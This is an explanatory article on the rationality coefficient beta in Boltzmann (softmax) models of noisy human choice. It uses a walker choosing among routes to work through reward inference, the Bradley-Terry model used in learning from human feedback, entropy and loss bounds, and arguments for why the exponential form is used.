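# The rationality coefficient beta in noisy-rationality models of human choice

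## What is a noisy-rationality model, and what does beta do in it?

A noisy-rationality model is a model of human choice in which people tend to pick good options but do not always pick the best one. The model assigns higher probabilities to options the person values more, and a single number, beta (β), sets how strongly the probabilities favour the better options. Psychologists and economists use these models to describe how people choose, while researchers in artificial intelligence often use them to infer what people want from their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They use its other usual name, Boltzmann rationality, which comes from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical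 physics, which has the same formula.

Noisy-rationality models include noise because a model of perfect choice can't account for even small mistakes. Suppose someone walks to work by the best of three routes on Monday and by the second-best on Tuesday. If people always took the action that best served their aims, Tuesday's walk would have a probability of zero, so an observer who assumes perfect choice has to conclude that the two routes are equally good. After enough slips, the only aims that fit the behaviour are those that value every route equally. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raise this difficulty in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of taxi drivers' routes. They note that often no set of aims makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This can happen because the driver acted imperfectly or because the model leaves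 out something that matters to the driver.

### The formula

The model needs four ingredients. The *objective* is what the modeller supposes the person is trying to achieve, in the form of a reward function: a rule that gives a number to each thing that can happen. The *action value* of an action *a*, written Q(a), is the total reward to expect from taking *a* and carrying on from there. The *choice set* is the list of options that, on the modeller's supposition, the person is choosing among. And *softmax* is the function that turns a list of values into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Put together:

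$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(b))}$$

The numerator is the weight of action *a*. Exponentiating keeps the weight positive even when the value is negative, and it turns equal differences in value into equal ratios of weight. The denominator adds up the weights of every option *b* in the choice set, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a fourth good route would therefore lower the probability of the other three, even though nothing about them had changed. Beta multiplies every value before it is exponentiated. A beta of zero removes the differences between values, so all options are equally probable, while a very large beta puts nearly all the probability on the best action.

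For example, a walker might choose between three routes, A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 6, with beta set to 1.

| Route | Value | Weight, exp(value) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22,026 | 72% |
| B | 9 | 8,103 | 27% |
| C | 6 | 403 | 1% |

The weights sum to about 30,533, and each option's probability is its weight divided by that sum. Adding 1,000 to all three values would not change the probabilities, because it would multiply each weight and the sum by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the values. An option's *gap* is how much less it is worth than the best option. B has a gap of 1 and C has a gap of 4, so the walker is about 20 times as likely to end up on B as on C.

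That last ratio distinguishes the model from a cruder one in which people choose at random some fixed share of the time. In the cruder model, the walker would choose C by mistake as often as B. The exponential makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. A model can also include both kinds of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that assumed people follow the exponential rule in 90% of cases and choose at random in the rest.

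### Predicting choices, and reading them backwards

So far the objective was known and the model produced predictions. The second use starts from the choices and asks about the objective; this is *reward inference*. It needs a list of candidate objectives, a prior probability for each, and Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid \text{objective}) \times P(\text{objective})$$

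The first factor on the right is the softmax formula again. Suppose a walker who wants to save time values routes A, B and C at 10, 9 and 6, while a walker who wants scenery values them at 6, 9 and 10. An observer who thinks the two aims equally likely sees the walker take route C. A time-saver takes C about 1% of the time and a scenery-lover 72%, so the observer's probability for scenery rises from 50% to about 98%. If the walker had taken B, the observer would have learned nothing about the walker's aim, because both kinds of walker take B 27% of the time.

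On the next day the walker takes A. If the choices are independent given the objective, their probabilities multiply, so the two choices cancel exactly and the observer is back at 50%. If the model assumed perfect choice instead of softmax, the first day's choice would have ruled out time-saving and the second day's would have ruled out scenery, leaving no candidate objective. More generally, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that as beta goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the objective must rate the chosen option at least as high as every other option in the choice set.

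The two uses also work in sequence. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, an observer watches an agent move, infers a probability for each possible goal, and then predicts the agent's path in a new environment by averaging the predictions for all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Most of the computation goes into the formula's denominator, because the observer has to sum over the whole choice set again for each candidate objective. Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference is often intractable and that researchers approximate it.

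### Single actions, whole trajectories and pairs

The model can describe a single choice among complete plans or a series of choices made along the way. A walker, for example, may choose a whole route before leaving or choose left or right at each corner. When the choice is among complete plans, the options are *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and the value of each is the total reward along it. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead apply softmax at every step and multiply the resulting probabilities, because where chance plays a part, a person responds to what happens along the way and cannot select a trajectory in advance.

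Applying softmax to whole paths can give different predictions from applying it to each decision, even for the same person with the same objective. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths to a destination. Softmax over whole paths gives each a probability of one third. Suppose instead that the person chooses at each fork, judging each turn by the best path that follows it. If one branch of the first fork is path 3 and the other splits later into paths 1 and 2, path 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. On the journey back, the same roads fork in a different order, so the percentages change. The predictions therefore depend on how the modeller describes the choice set, and a poor description causes errors in them that do not show up as errors in beta or in the values.

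In step-by-step models, the definition of Q also depends on what "carrying on from there" means. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the value of continuing optimally. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe assume the agent keeps choosing noisily by the same rule, so in their model beta affects the action values as well as the choice among them.

The smallest useful choice set has two members. Divide top and bottom of the formula by the weight of the first option and it becomes

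$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(Q(A) - Q(B)))}$$

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference in value goes from very negative to very positive, and equals one half when the two options are equally good. With beta at 1, the walker has a predicted 73% chance of choosing A when the only options are A and B, and a 98% chance when they are A and C. Statisticians call the pairwise form the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It is the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people say which of two behaviours or texts they prefer and a system fits a reward function to their answers.

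The same model covers less obvious kinds of behaviour once someone specifies the choice set. Ghosal and colleagues model a person who halts a robot as choosing one stopping time from all the times they could have pressed the button. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between "off" and doing nothing, which they interpret as a comparison between what the robot had done so far and what it was about to do. They warn that in any such case the modeller may get the implicit choice set wrong, because nobody observes it.

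### A short history

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a general theory of choice probabilities of this kind. His choice axiom requires that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available, a condition now called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The walker's choices satisfy it because A is 2.7 times as probable as B whether or not route C is open. Luce's rule gives every option a positive weight and makes its probability proportional to that weight. Noisy-rationality models also assume that the weight is the exponential of beta times the option's value, an assumption with several competing justifications.

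In the 2000s cognitive scientists began using the formula to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. In the approach Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called inverse planning, an observer has a model of how goals lead to actions and uses it in reverse to infer the goal. The noise is part of the observer's model of other people and allows for occasional unexplained detours. Their 2007 paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested versions of the idea on 16 people who watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each alien was heading for. The researchers tried values of beta from 0.25 to 4. When the model allowed only one fixed goal and attributed every detour to noise, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 at best. When it also allowed the alien to change goals, the best correlation was 0.98, so beta mattered less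 in this experiment than which goals the model allowed.

Meanwhile, AI researchers working separately on *inverse reinforcement learning* were trying to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form based on the exponential rule. They wanted a probability distribution over reward functions because a few observed actions are usually compatible with many of them, and they did not want to assume that the expert was infallible. They tried the method on two simulated agents, one that had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than an earlier algorithm did. Neither agent had been built to follow the softmax rule, which makes the test somewhat stronger, although simulated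 agents are still very different from people.

A year later, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, using a formula without beta. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips not used for fitting, the path model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 53.0% of cases, compared with 50.4% for a model that applied softmax turn by turn. The improvement is statistically significant but small.

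### Notation, and the missing beta

Ramachandran and Amir write alpha for the coefficient that most later work calls beta, and economists who study games tend to write lambda. Other researchers use the *temperature*, 1/β, and call beta the *inverse temperature*. Temperature falls as beta rises, so a high temperature means noisy choices and a low one means choices close to the best action.

Much published work leaves out beta, which, as Ghosal and colleagues point out, amounts to setting it to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues say the same of the plain Bradley-Terry model in learning from human feedback. How much this matters depends on where the values come from. Only the product of beta and Q appears in the formula, so doubling every value and halving beta leaves the predictions unchanged. A system that learns its values from scratch, as Ziebart's did when it learned a weight for each type of road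 and turn, can therefore absorb beta into the scale of those values, and nothing is lost as long as one beta suits all the data. But if something else has already fixed the scale, setting beta to 1 is a substantive claim. If the walker's values are in minutes saved, it means that a route one minute faster than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If they are in hours, it means that the route must be a whole hour faster to have the same effect.

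The beta in direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's comparisons, is easily confused with the rationality coefficient because it appears in a logistic curve that looks just like the pairwise formula above. That beta sets a training penalty rather than describing a person. The higher it is, the more heavily the method penalises the language model for drifting from the version it started from. The method represents the people who made the comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry model, which leaves out their rationality coefficient and so fixes it at 1.

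## How does beta change the spread of predicted actions?

Take any two actions *a* and *b* from the same choice set. The softmax formula divides both of their weights by the same total, so the total cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(a))}{\exp(\beta\,Q(b))} = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(a)-Q(b))\big)$$

This ratio is the odds of *a* against *b*. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, follows a very simple rule:

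$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,(Q(a)-Q(b))$$

The log-odds between two actions equal beta times the difference in their values. Doubling beta therefore doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds. With beta at 1, the walker from the earlier example favours route A over B by 2.7 to 1 and over C by 55 to 1. With beta at 2, these odds rise to 7.4 to 1 and nearly 3,000 to 1.

Beta also determines how much a given difference in value matters. A difference of 1/β multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 3/β multiplies them by about 20. If beta is 0.1, the model predicts a nearly even split between two routes that differ by one unit, 52.5% to 47.5%. If beta is 10, the same difference produces odds of about 22,000 to 1.

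In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) study the same operation in machine-learning classifiers and language models, where engineers use it to make predictions more or less confident. They describe a shortcut that also works here. Raising each probability for a beta of 1 to the power of a new beta, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the predictions for the new beta without requiring the values. Squaring the walker's three probabilities and rescaling gives 88%, 12% and 0.03%, the predictions for a beta of 2.

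### The three routes at five values of beta

The table applies the formula to routes A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 6. The expected loss is the probability-weighted average gap in value between the chosen route and A. The entropy, $H = -\sum_a P(a)\ln P(a)$, is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, when all are equally probable.

| Beta | A | B | C | Entropy | Expected loss |
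|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.0006% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Route C drops out early, because its gap is four times B's. Route B behaves less obviously: its share goes up before it goes down. The reason is in the derivative of the softmax formula,

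$$\frac{dP(a)}{d\beta} = P(a)\,\big(Q(a)-\bar Q\big)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average value of the predicted choice at the current beta. An option gains probability as long as it is worth more than that average. At a beta of zero the average is 8.33, so B, worth 9, gains. The average keeps climbing as A takes over, and it passes 9 when beta reaches about 0.27. B peaks there at 36% and declines afterwards. This means that the share of a middling option can be a poor guide to beta. A walker who takes B on 35% of days might have a beta of 0.08 or of 0.5.

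### Zero, infinity and negative values

At a beta of zero every weight is exp(0), which is 1, so each of *n* options has probability 1/*n*.

For the opposite limit it helps to divide the top and bottom of the formula by the weight of the best option, which leaves only gaps:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\text{gap}(a))}{\sum_b \exp(-\beta\,\text{gap}(b))}$$

As beta grows, every term with a positive gap shrinks towards zero, while the best option's term stays at 1. In the limit, all the probability is on the best option, or split equally if several tie for best. At any finite beta, every option keeps some probability. Separating nearly tied options takes a large beta. If the runner-up is only 0.01 worse, beta has to reach about 300 before the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the best option.

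The uniform distribution at a beta of zero is a modelling choice. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, multiply each exponential by a prior probability, which describes how the person would act before weighing up the options. In their version, a beta of zero returns the prior, so a walker who takes route C nine days in ten out of habit would keep doing so. The plain formula is the special case in which the prior gives every option the same probability.

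Their formula also allows beta to be negative, which reverses the ranking. At a beta of −1, the walker takes C 94% of the time, B 5% and A 2%. In the limit of minus infinity, the person always picks the worst option, and Ortega and Braun call such a person "anti-rational". Choices alone can't distinguish this person from an ordinary one with the opposite aims, because multiplying beta by −1 has the same effect as multiplying every value by −1. Most researchers, including Kaufmann and colleagues, keep beta at zero or above and represent reversed preferences in the objective instead.

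### Average value rises and entropy falls

In the table, the expected loss shrinks at every step. This happens for any set of values, and the proof takes one line. The average value is $\bar Q = \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)$. Differentiating it and substituting the derivative of P(a) from above gives

$$\frac{d\bar Q}{d\beta} = \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)\,\big(Q(a)-\bar Q\big) = \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)^2 - \bar Q^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

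The average value rises with beta at a rate equal to the variance of the values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This variance is positive unless all the options are worth the same, so a higher beta otherwise gives a strictly higher average. For the walker, the variance is 2.9 at a beta of 0, 0.38 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. Raising beta from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1.35 units per trip to the average, while raising it from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.05.

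Because the average moves in only one direction as beta increases, each value between the averages for random and perfect choice corresponds to exactly one beta. Jeon and colleagues use this to convert between beta and the shortfall a person is content with. For example, a walker who falls half a unit short per trip on average has a beta of about 0.67.

The entropy has a similar derivative. Write Z for the denominator of the softmax formula. Then ln P(a) is βQ(a) − ln Z, and putting this into the definition of entropy gives $H = \ln Z - \beta\bar Q$. The derivative of ln Z is $\bar Q$, so two terms cancel and we get the result that Mattei and Loureiro prove:

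$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \bar Q - \bar Q - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Q) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

The spread of predicted actions, measured by entropy, is greatest when beta is zero and falls as beta moves away from zero in either direction. Near zero the entropy changes little, because its derivative contains a factor of beta, even though the average value may be rising quickly. At a beta of 0.1, the walker's entropy is only 1% below its maximum, but the expected loss has already fallen by a sixth. Choices that look almost random can therefore still favour better options by a fair amount.

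The finding that spread narrows as beta rises does not depend on measuring spread by entropy. Mattei and Loureiro cite an older, stronger theorem, which implies that as beta rises, the combined share of the best option, of the best two, of the best three and so on can only rise or stay level. They warn that averages over different situations need not follow this pattern. Suppose route A beats route B by 5 units on half of all days, and B beats A by 1 on the other half. At a beta of zero, the walker uses each route half the time. At 0.5, the walker nearly always picks A on the days it is better but only modestly favours B on the others, so A's overall share is 65%. At a very high beta, the walker picks the better route every day and the overall split returns to half and half, so counts of how often each route is used can't distinguish this case from a beta of zero.

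### A ceiling on the expected loss

The entropy formula also limits how much a noisy chooser can lose. Measured in gaps, it reads

$$H = \ln\sum_a \exp(-\beta\,\text{gap}(a)) + \beta \times \text{expected loss}$$

The best option contributes 1 to the sum, so the logarithm is at least zero. Beta times the expected loss is then at most H, and H is at most the logarithm of the number of options. Dividing by beta gives

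$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{\ln(\text{number of actions})}{\beta}$$

*Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves the same inequality differently. The inequality holds for any values, so it can be used before they are known, but it can be very loose. For the walker, the ceiling is 1.10 at a beta of 1, where the actual loss is 0.32, and 0.11 at a beta of 10, where the actual loss is 0.00005. With a fixed positive gap, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as beta grows, while the ceiling shrinks only in proportion to 1/β.

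The expected loss comes closer to the ceiling when many rivals are moderately worse than the best option, so that they are chosen often and the loss is substantial when they are. With 1,000 equal rivals and a beta of 1, the expected loss is greatest when the gap is about 5.4. It is then 4.4, against a ceiling of 6.9.

### More options, more spread

The log-odds rule covers one pair of options at a time, and it's easy to forget how the pairs add up. Suppose that one action is best and *N* rivals are each worse by a gap *D*. The formula becomes

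$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{1}{1 + N\exp(-\beta D)}$$

The best action reaches a probability of 50% when $N\exp(-\beta D) = 1$, or $\beta = \ln(N)/D$. The following numbers are for a gap of one unit.

| Rivals | Best action at beta = 1 | Best action at beta = 10 | Beta needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 99.99% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 21% | 99.95% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2% | 13.8 |

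In every cell of the second column, the best action is 2.7 times as likely as any particular rival. With 1,000 rivals, though, the person almost always ends up with one of them. So a beta of 1 can describe someone who usually finds the best option or someone who practically never does, depending on how many alternatives there are and how far behind they lie. (The number of alternatives is partly up to the modeller, since near-duplicates listed separately count as extra rivals.)

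*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version without assuming equal rivals. The paper studies neural networks that use softmax to pick one item from a list, and whose choices become less sharp when the list is longer than those in training. If the best and worst of *n* options differ in value by δ, no option's probability can exceed $\exp(\beta\delta)/n$. With a beta of 1 and values that span four units, as the walker's do, the limit is 55/*n*, so no option on a list of 1,000 can have a probability above 5.5%. As long as beta and the range of values stay fixed, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, even for the best option.

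Beta needs to rise only modestly to offset additional rivals, because the required value grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand equal rivals to a million only doubles the beta at which the best action reaches a probability of 50%. The shift from rarely choosing the best action to usually choosing it is also fairly abrupt. Raising its probability from 10% to 90% requires increasing beta by 4.4/*D*, however many rivals there are.

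### Continuous actions

Some choices come in degrees, such as when to leave home. The sum in the denominator then becomes an integral, and the formula gives a probability density. Suppose there is an ideal departure time $a^*$, and the value of leaving at time *a* falls with the square of the error:

$$Q(a) = -c\,(a-a^*)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(a) \propto \exp\big(-\beta c\,(a-a^*)^2\big)$$

Predicted departure times follow a bell curve centred on the ideal time, with variance 1/(2βc), where leaving *x* minutes early or late lowers utility by *cx*². If *c* is 0.02, leaving ten minutes early or late lowers utility by 2 units, and a beta of 1 predicts departures with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Halving that to 2.5 minutes requires a beta of 4, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of beta.

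The expected loss here is *c* times the variance. This equals 1/(2β), which doesn't depend on *c*. Making the penalty four times as steep halves the typical error, which cuts the average squared error to a quarter and leaves the expected loss unchanged. The earlier ceiling doesn't help here because the number of possible departure times, and therefore its logarithm, is infinite, but the expected loss is still finite.

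When actions are continuous, choosing at random can mean different things. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the exponential rule needs a reference measure, which specifies in advance which ranges of actions count as equally large, and that picking one is an additional modelling decision. Suppose beta is zero and a walker covers one kilometre at between 3 and 6 kilometres per hour. If the modeller spreads the probability evenly over speeds, the walker exceeds 4.5 kilometres per hour half the time. If the modeller spreads it evenly over journey times, which run from 10 to 20 minutes, the walker exceeds that speed only a third of the time. The choice of measure matters less at higher beta, because the probabilities depend more on the objective.

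### Long sequences of choices

The chance of always choosing the best option falls as the number of choices grows. Suppose the walker chooses among the same three routes on ten mornings, with a beta of 1 and each choice independent of the others. The walker has a 72% chance of taking the best route each morning, but only about a 4% chance (0.72^10) of taking it on all ten. Raising that to 50% would require a beta of about 2.6.

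In this example, applying beta to each morning's choice gives the same predictions as applying it to the whole fortnight's plan. There are 59,049 possible sequences of ten choices, and the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its choices. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so a single softmax over all the sequences is equivalent to ten separate ones. The predictions differ if later rewards count for less, as they do in the whole-trajectory model with a discount factor that Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) use in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the tenth choice has an effective beta of 0.35 instead of 1, and the chance of the best route that morning drops from 72% to 51%.

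Applying beta to each step and applying it to whole trajectories can give different predictions when one choice determines what the person can choose next. For example, a walker at a fork can take the main road, which has a guaranteed reward of 9, or enter an old town with 1,001 alleys, one of which has a reward of 10 and the rest nothing. At a beta of zero, the step-by-step model predicts an even chance of entering the old town. The whole-trajectory model gives equal probability to each of the 1,002 complete paths, and all but one go through the old town, so it predicts that the walker almost certainly enters. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) notes that both kinds of beta range from random to optimal behaviour, but in different ways.

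*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) criticizes the step-by-step version for label bias, meaning that a path's probability depends on how many branching points it passes. But in the old town example, the whole-trajectory prediction doesn't seem more natural, because an aimless walker at a fork might well take either branch with equal probability.

The two models can make different predictions even at infinite beta. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, they disagree at every beta about the probabilities of the three equally good paths. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) shows that in the whole-trajectory model, the probability of a turn at very high beta still depends on how many of the best paths continue from it.

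The whole-trajectory model does have a step-by-step form, as Laidlaw and Dragan explain, but it uses different action values. The step-by-step model above applies softmax to optimal action values, a version that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes as one of the most common models in inverse reinforcement learning. The alternative replaces the value of the best available action with a *soft value*:

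$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \exp(\beta\,Q(a))$$

The soft value equals the average value of the predicted choice plus a bonus of H/β, where H measures the spread of that choice. With *n* actions, the soft value can exceed the value of the best action by up to ln(*n*)/β. At a beta of 0.3, the soft value of the old town is 23, even though nothing in it is worth more than 10. A walker with soft values enters the old town 99% of the time, compared with 57% for a walker with optimal values.

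### Does a higher beta always bring a better result?

For a single choice with fixed action values, the variance argument shows that the expected return never falls as beta rises. In a sequence of choices, however, the soft values of early actions change with beta. Pitis includes a proof, which he describes as standard, that the result also holds in this case when a person chooses by soft values.

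The proof compares two people who differ only in temperature, which is 1/β. Call the lower temperature α₁ and the higher one α₂. Write J for a person's expected return and H for the total entropy of their choices along the way, discounted in the same way as the return. Choosing by soft values at temperature α turns out to maximise J + αH, so each person does at least as well by their own standard as the other would:

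$$J_1 + \alpha_1 H_1 \ge J_2 + \alpha_1 H_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2 + \alpha_2 H_2 \ge J_1 + \alpha_2 H_1$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves $(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)(H_2-H_1) \ge 0$, so the person with the higher temperature has at least as much entropy. The first inequality then gives $J_1 - J_2 \ge \alpha_1(H_2-H_1) \ge 0$, so the person with the lower temperature, and therefore the higher beta, does at least as well.

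Raising beta can lower the average return if the walker uses optimal values instead of soft values. In the old town, a walker who uses optimal values gets an average return of 4.5 at a beta of zero but only 3.9 at a beta of 0.3. The higher beta draws the walker towards the old town, because the best alley is worth more than the main road, but it is still far too low for the walker to find that alley among the thousand others. At a beta of 1, the return rises to 9.4. With soft values, the return starts at only 0.02 and increases with beta.

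Entropy can also rise with beta when beta is applied to each choice in a sequence separately. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two successive choices, meant for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a beta of 1, the first choice is split 51 to 49. The slightly likelier option leads to another 51–49 choice, and the other leads to one split 99 to 1. Raising beta from 2 to 10 makes the first choice more predictable but leads more often to the 51–49 second choice. The entropy of the whole sequence rises from 1.05 to 1.08, before falling again at higher values of beta. This can't happen when beta is applied to the sequence as a whole, because the sequence is then one softmax choice and the earlier derivative applies.

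Pitis also extends the ceiling on losses to sequences. If the discount factor is at most γ, which is below 1, a person who chooses by soft values falls short of the best possible return by no more than

$$\frac{\ln(\text{number of actions})}{\beta\,(1-\gamma)}$$

The extra factor grows as distant rewards count for more. At γ = 0.99, it raises the ceiling to 100 times its value for a single choice.

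Both results assume that later rewards always count for less than earlier ones. Pitis shows what can go wrong without this assumption, using the example of a person who repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything that follows, while the risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. The best plan is to play safe forever, which is worth 20. Doubling the weight of the future would be worthwhile only if the future were worth more than 25, but at a low beta the bonus for spread can raise the soft value above 25, and each increase then leads to another. Below a beta of about 0.38, the equation for the soft value has no finite solution, so the model makes no prediction.

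## Why an exponential, and what does each justification make beta measure?

Many rules make better options more probable without using an exponential. For instance, the walker could choose each route with probability proportional to its value, taking A, B and C (worth 10, 9 and 6) on 40%, 36% and 24% of days. At least five arguments support using the exponential instead. They start from different accounts of why choices vary, so they give beta different meanings.

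### Odds that depend only on the difference in value

Luce's choice axiom allows rules other than the exponential, such as choosing options with probability proportional to their value. Pitis uses a stronger condition, that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their values.

Write ψ(*d*) for the odds of choosing one option over another that is worth *d* less. Now take three options, with *a* worth *d*₁ more than *b*, and *b* worth *d*₂ more than *c*. The odds of *a* against *c* are the odds of *a* against *b* multiplied by the odds of *b* against *c*, so

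$$\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

Differences in value add up, while odds multiply. It follows that ψ(2) is ψ(1) squared, ψ(3) is ψ(1) cubed, and ψ(½) is the square root of ψ(1). The same reasoning gives ψ(*d*) = ψ(1)^*d* for every fraction *d*. If better options are always more probable than worse ones, ψ can only increase, which leaves no room for it to depart from this curve between the fractions. Writing β for the logarithm of ψ(1) gives

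$$\psi(d)=\exp(\beta d)$$

In this derivation, beta is just a constant, the log-odds that correspond to one unit of value. The argument does not explain why the walker ever takes route C.

The exponential comes from assuming that the odds between two options depend on the difference in their values. If the odds depended on the ratio instead, the same argument would make each option's weight a power of its value, and a power of 1 would mean choosing in proportion to value. Differences make more sense when the zero point of value is arbitrary, as in standard expected utility theory, because ratios are then arbitrary too. The unit of value is also arbitrary in that theory, so the argument leaves the size of beta open.

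### The best option after hidden noise

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that people compare momentary impressions of the options. Each impression is the option's value plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the highest total. This account gives exactly the softmax formula if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right-hand tail. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley.

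An error *X* from the Gumbel distribution falls below *x* with probability

$$\Pr(X \le x)=\exp\big(-e^{-\beta x}\big)$$

Write $w_b$ for the softmax weight exp(βQ(*b*)) and *W* for the sum of all the weights. The noisy value of option *b* then falls below a level *t* with probability $\exp(-w_b e^{-\beta t})$. Since the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that every option falls below *t* is $\exp(-W e^{-\beta t})$. The probability density for option *a* landing at *t* with all the others below it is

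$$\beta w_a e^{-\beta t}\exp(-W e^{-\beta t})=\frac{w_a}{W}\times \beta W e^{-\beta t}\exp(-W e^{-\beta t})$$

Everything after the multiplication sign is the density of the highest noisy value. It integrates to 1 over all levels *t*, so the chance of choosing *a* is $w_a/W$, which is the softmax formula.

Beta now measures how small the noise is. The standard deviation of the errors is π/(√6 β), or about 1.28/β, which is about 1.3 units when beta is 1 and 13 units when beta is 0.1.

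Other kinds of noise don't produce softmax. Pitis gives an example in which option *a* is worth 2 or 5, option *b* is worth 0 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the person draws one value for each option and picks the higher, *a* wins in three of the four combinations, so the odds of *a* over *b* are 3 to 1. If we add a third option that is always worth 3, it wins one of the combinations that *a* used to win. *b* still wins one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

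Yellott gives a reason to expect Gumbel errors in particular. Suppose a person chooses between a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one drink from ten identical coffees, ten teas and ten milks. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Yellott proves that, among models of Thurstone's kind, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. The largest of *k* Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by ln(*k*)/β, and the shift is the same for every drink. But the argument requires an independent error for each of the ten identical coffees, and it's hard to see why a person would misjudge them separately.

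Economists often read the noise as everything that affects the choice but that the analyst can't observe, so it need not be a mistake by the person. The walker may take route B on days when there are letters to post, because it passes the post office. The choice is then the best one available each day, and it looks random only to someone who doesn't know about the letters.

The formula is the same on both readings, but the walker's average result differs. At a beta of 1, a walker who makes errors gets 9.68 on average. If the noise instead consists of real benefits that average zero for each route, the walker gains by choosing the best route each day and gets the soft value, 10.33, on average, which is more than A is worth on an average day. On the economists' reading, beta also depends on what the analyst knows. It would rise if the analyst found out about the letters and added them to the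 model, even if the walker's behaviour stayed the same.

### Why pairs of options aren't enough

With only two options, Luce's axiom rules nothing out, because there is no third option to affect the odds. The derivation of the exponential also needs a third option, to link the odds of *a* against *b* with those of *b* against *c*. Pitis notes that, with two options, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the axiom, as long as the two probabilities sum to one. So the axiom doesn't imply the logistic curve that is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the curve is a natural choice there.

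The noise account has a similar gap. Yellott shows that other distributions besides the Gumbel also produce the logistic curve for pairs, although they are peculiar. Once people also choose from sets of three, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces softmax. Choices from three options don't identify every error distribution, however. Yellott later found two different ones that no experiment with three options could distinguish.

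Thurstone himself tentatively assumed normally distributed errors, which gives the *probit model*. For choices between two options, it predicts nearly the same probabilities as softmax. With the spread of the errors set to match a beta of 1 as closely as possible, the probit model gives the walker a 72.2% chance of choosing A over B, compared with 73.1% for softmax. A good chance of detecting this difference would require about 17,000 choices between A and B, and a slight change in the assumed spread would remove the difference.

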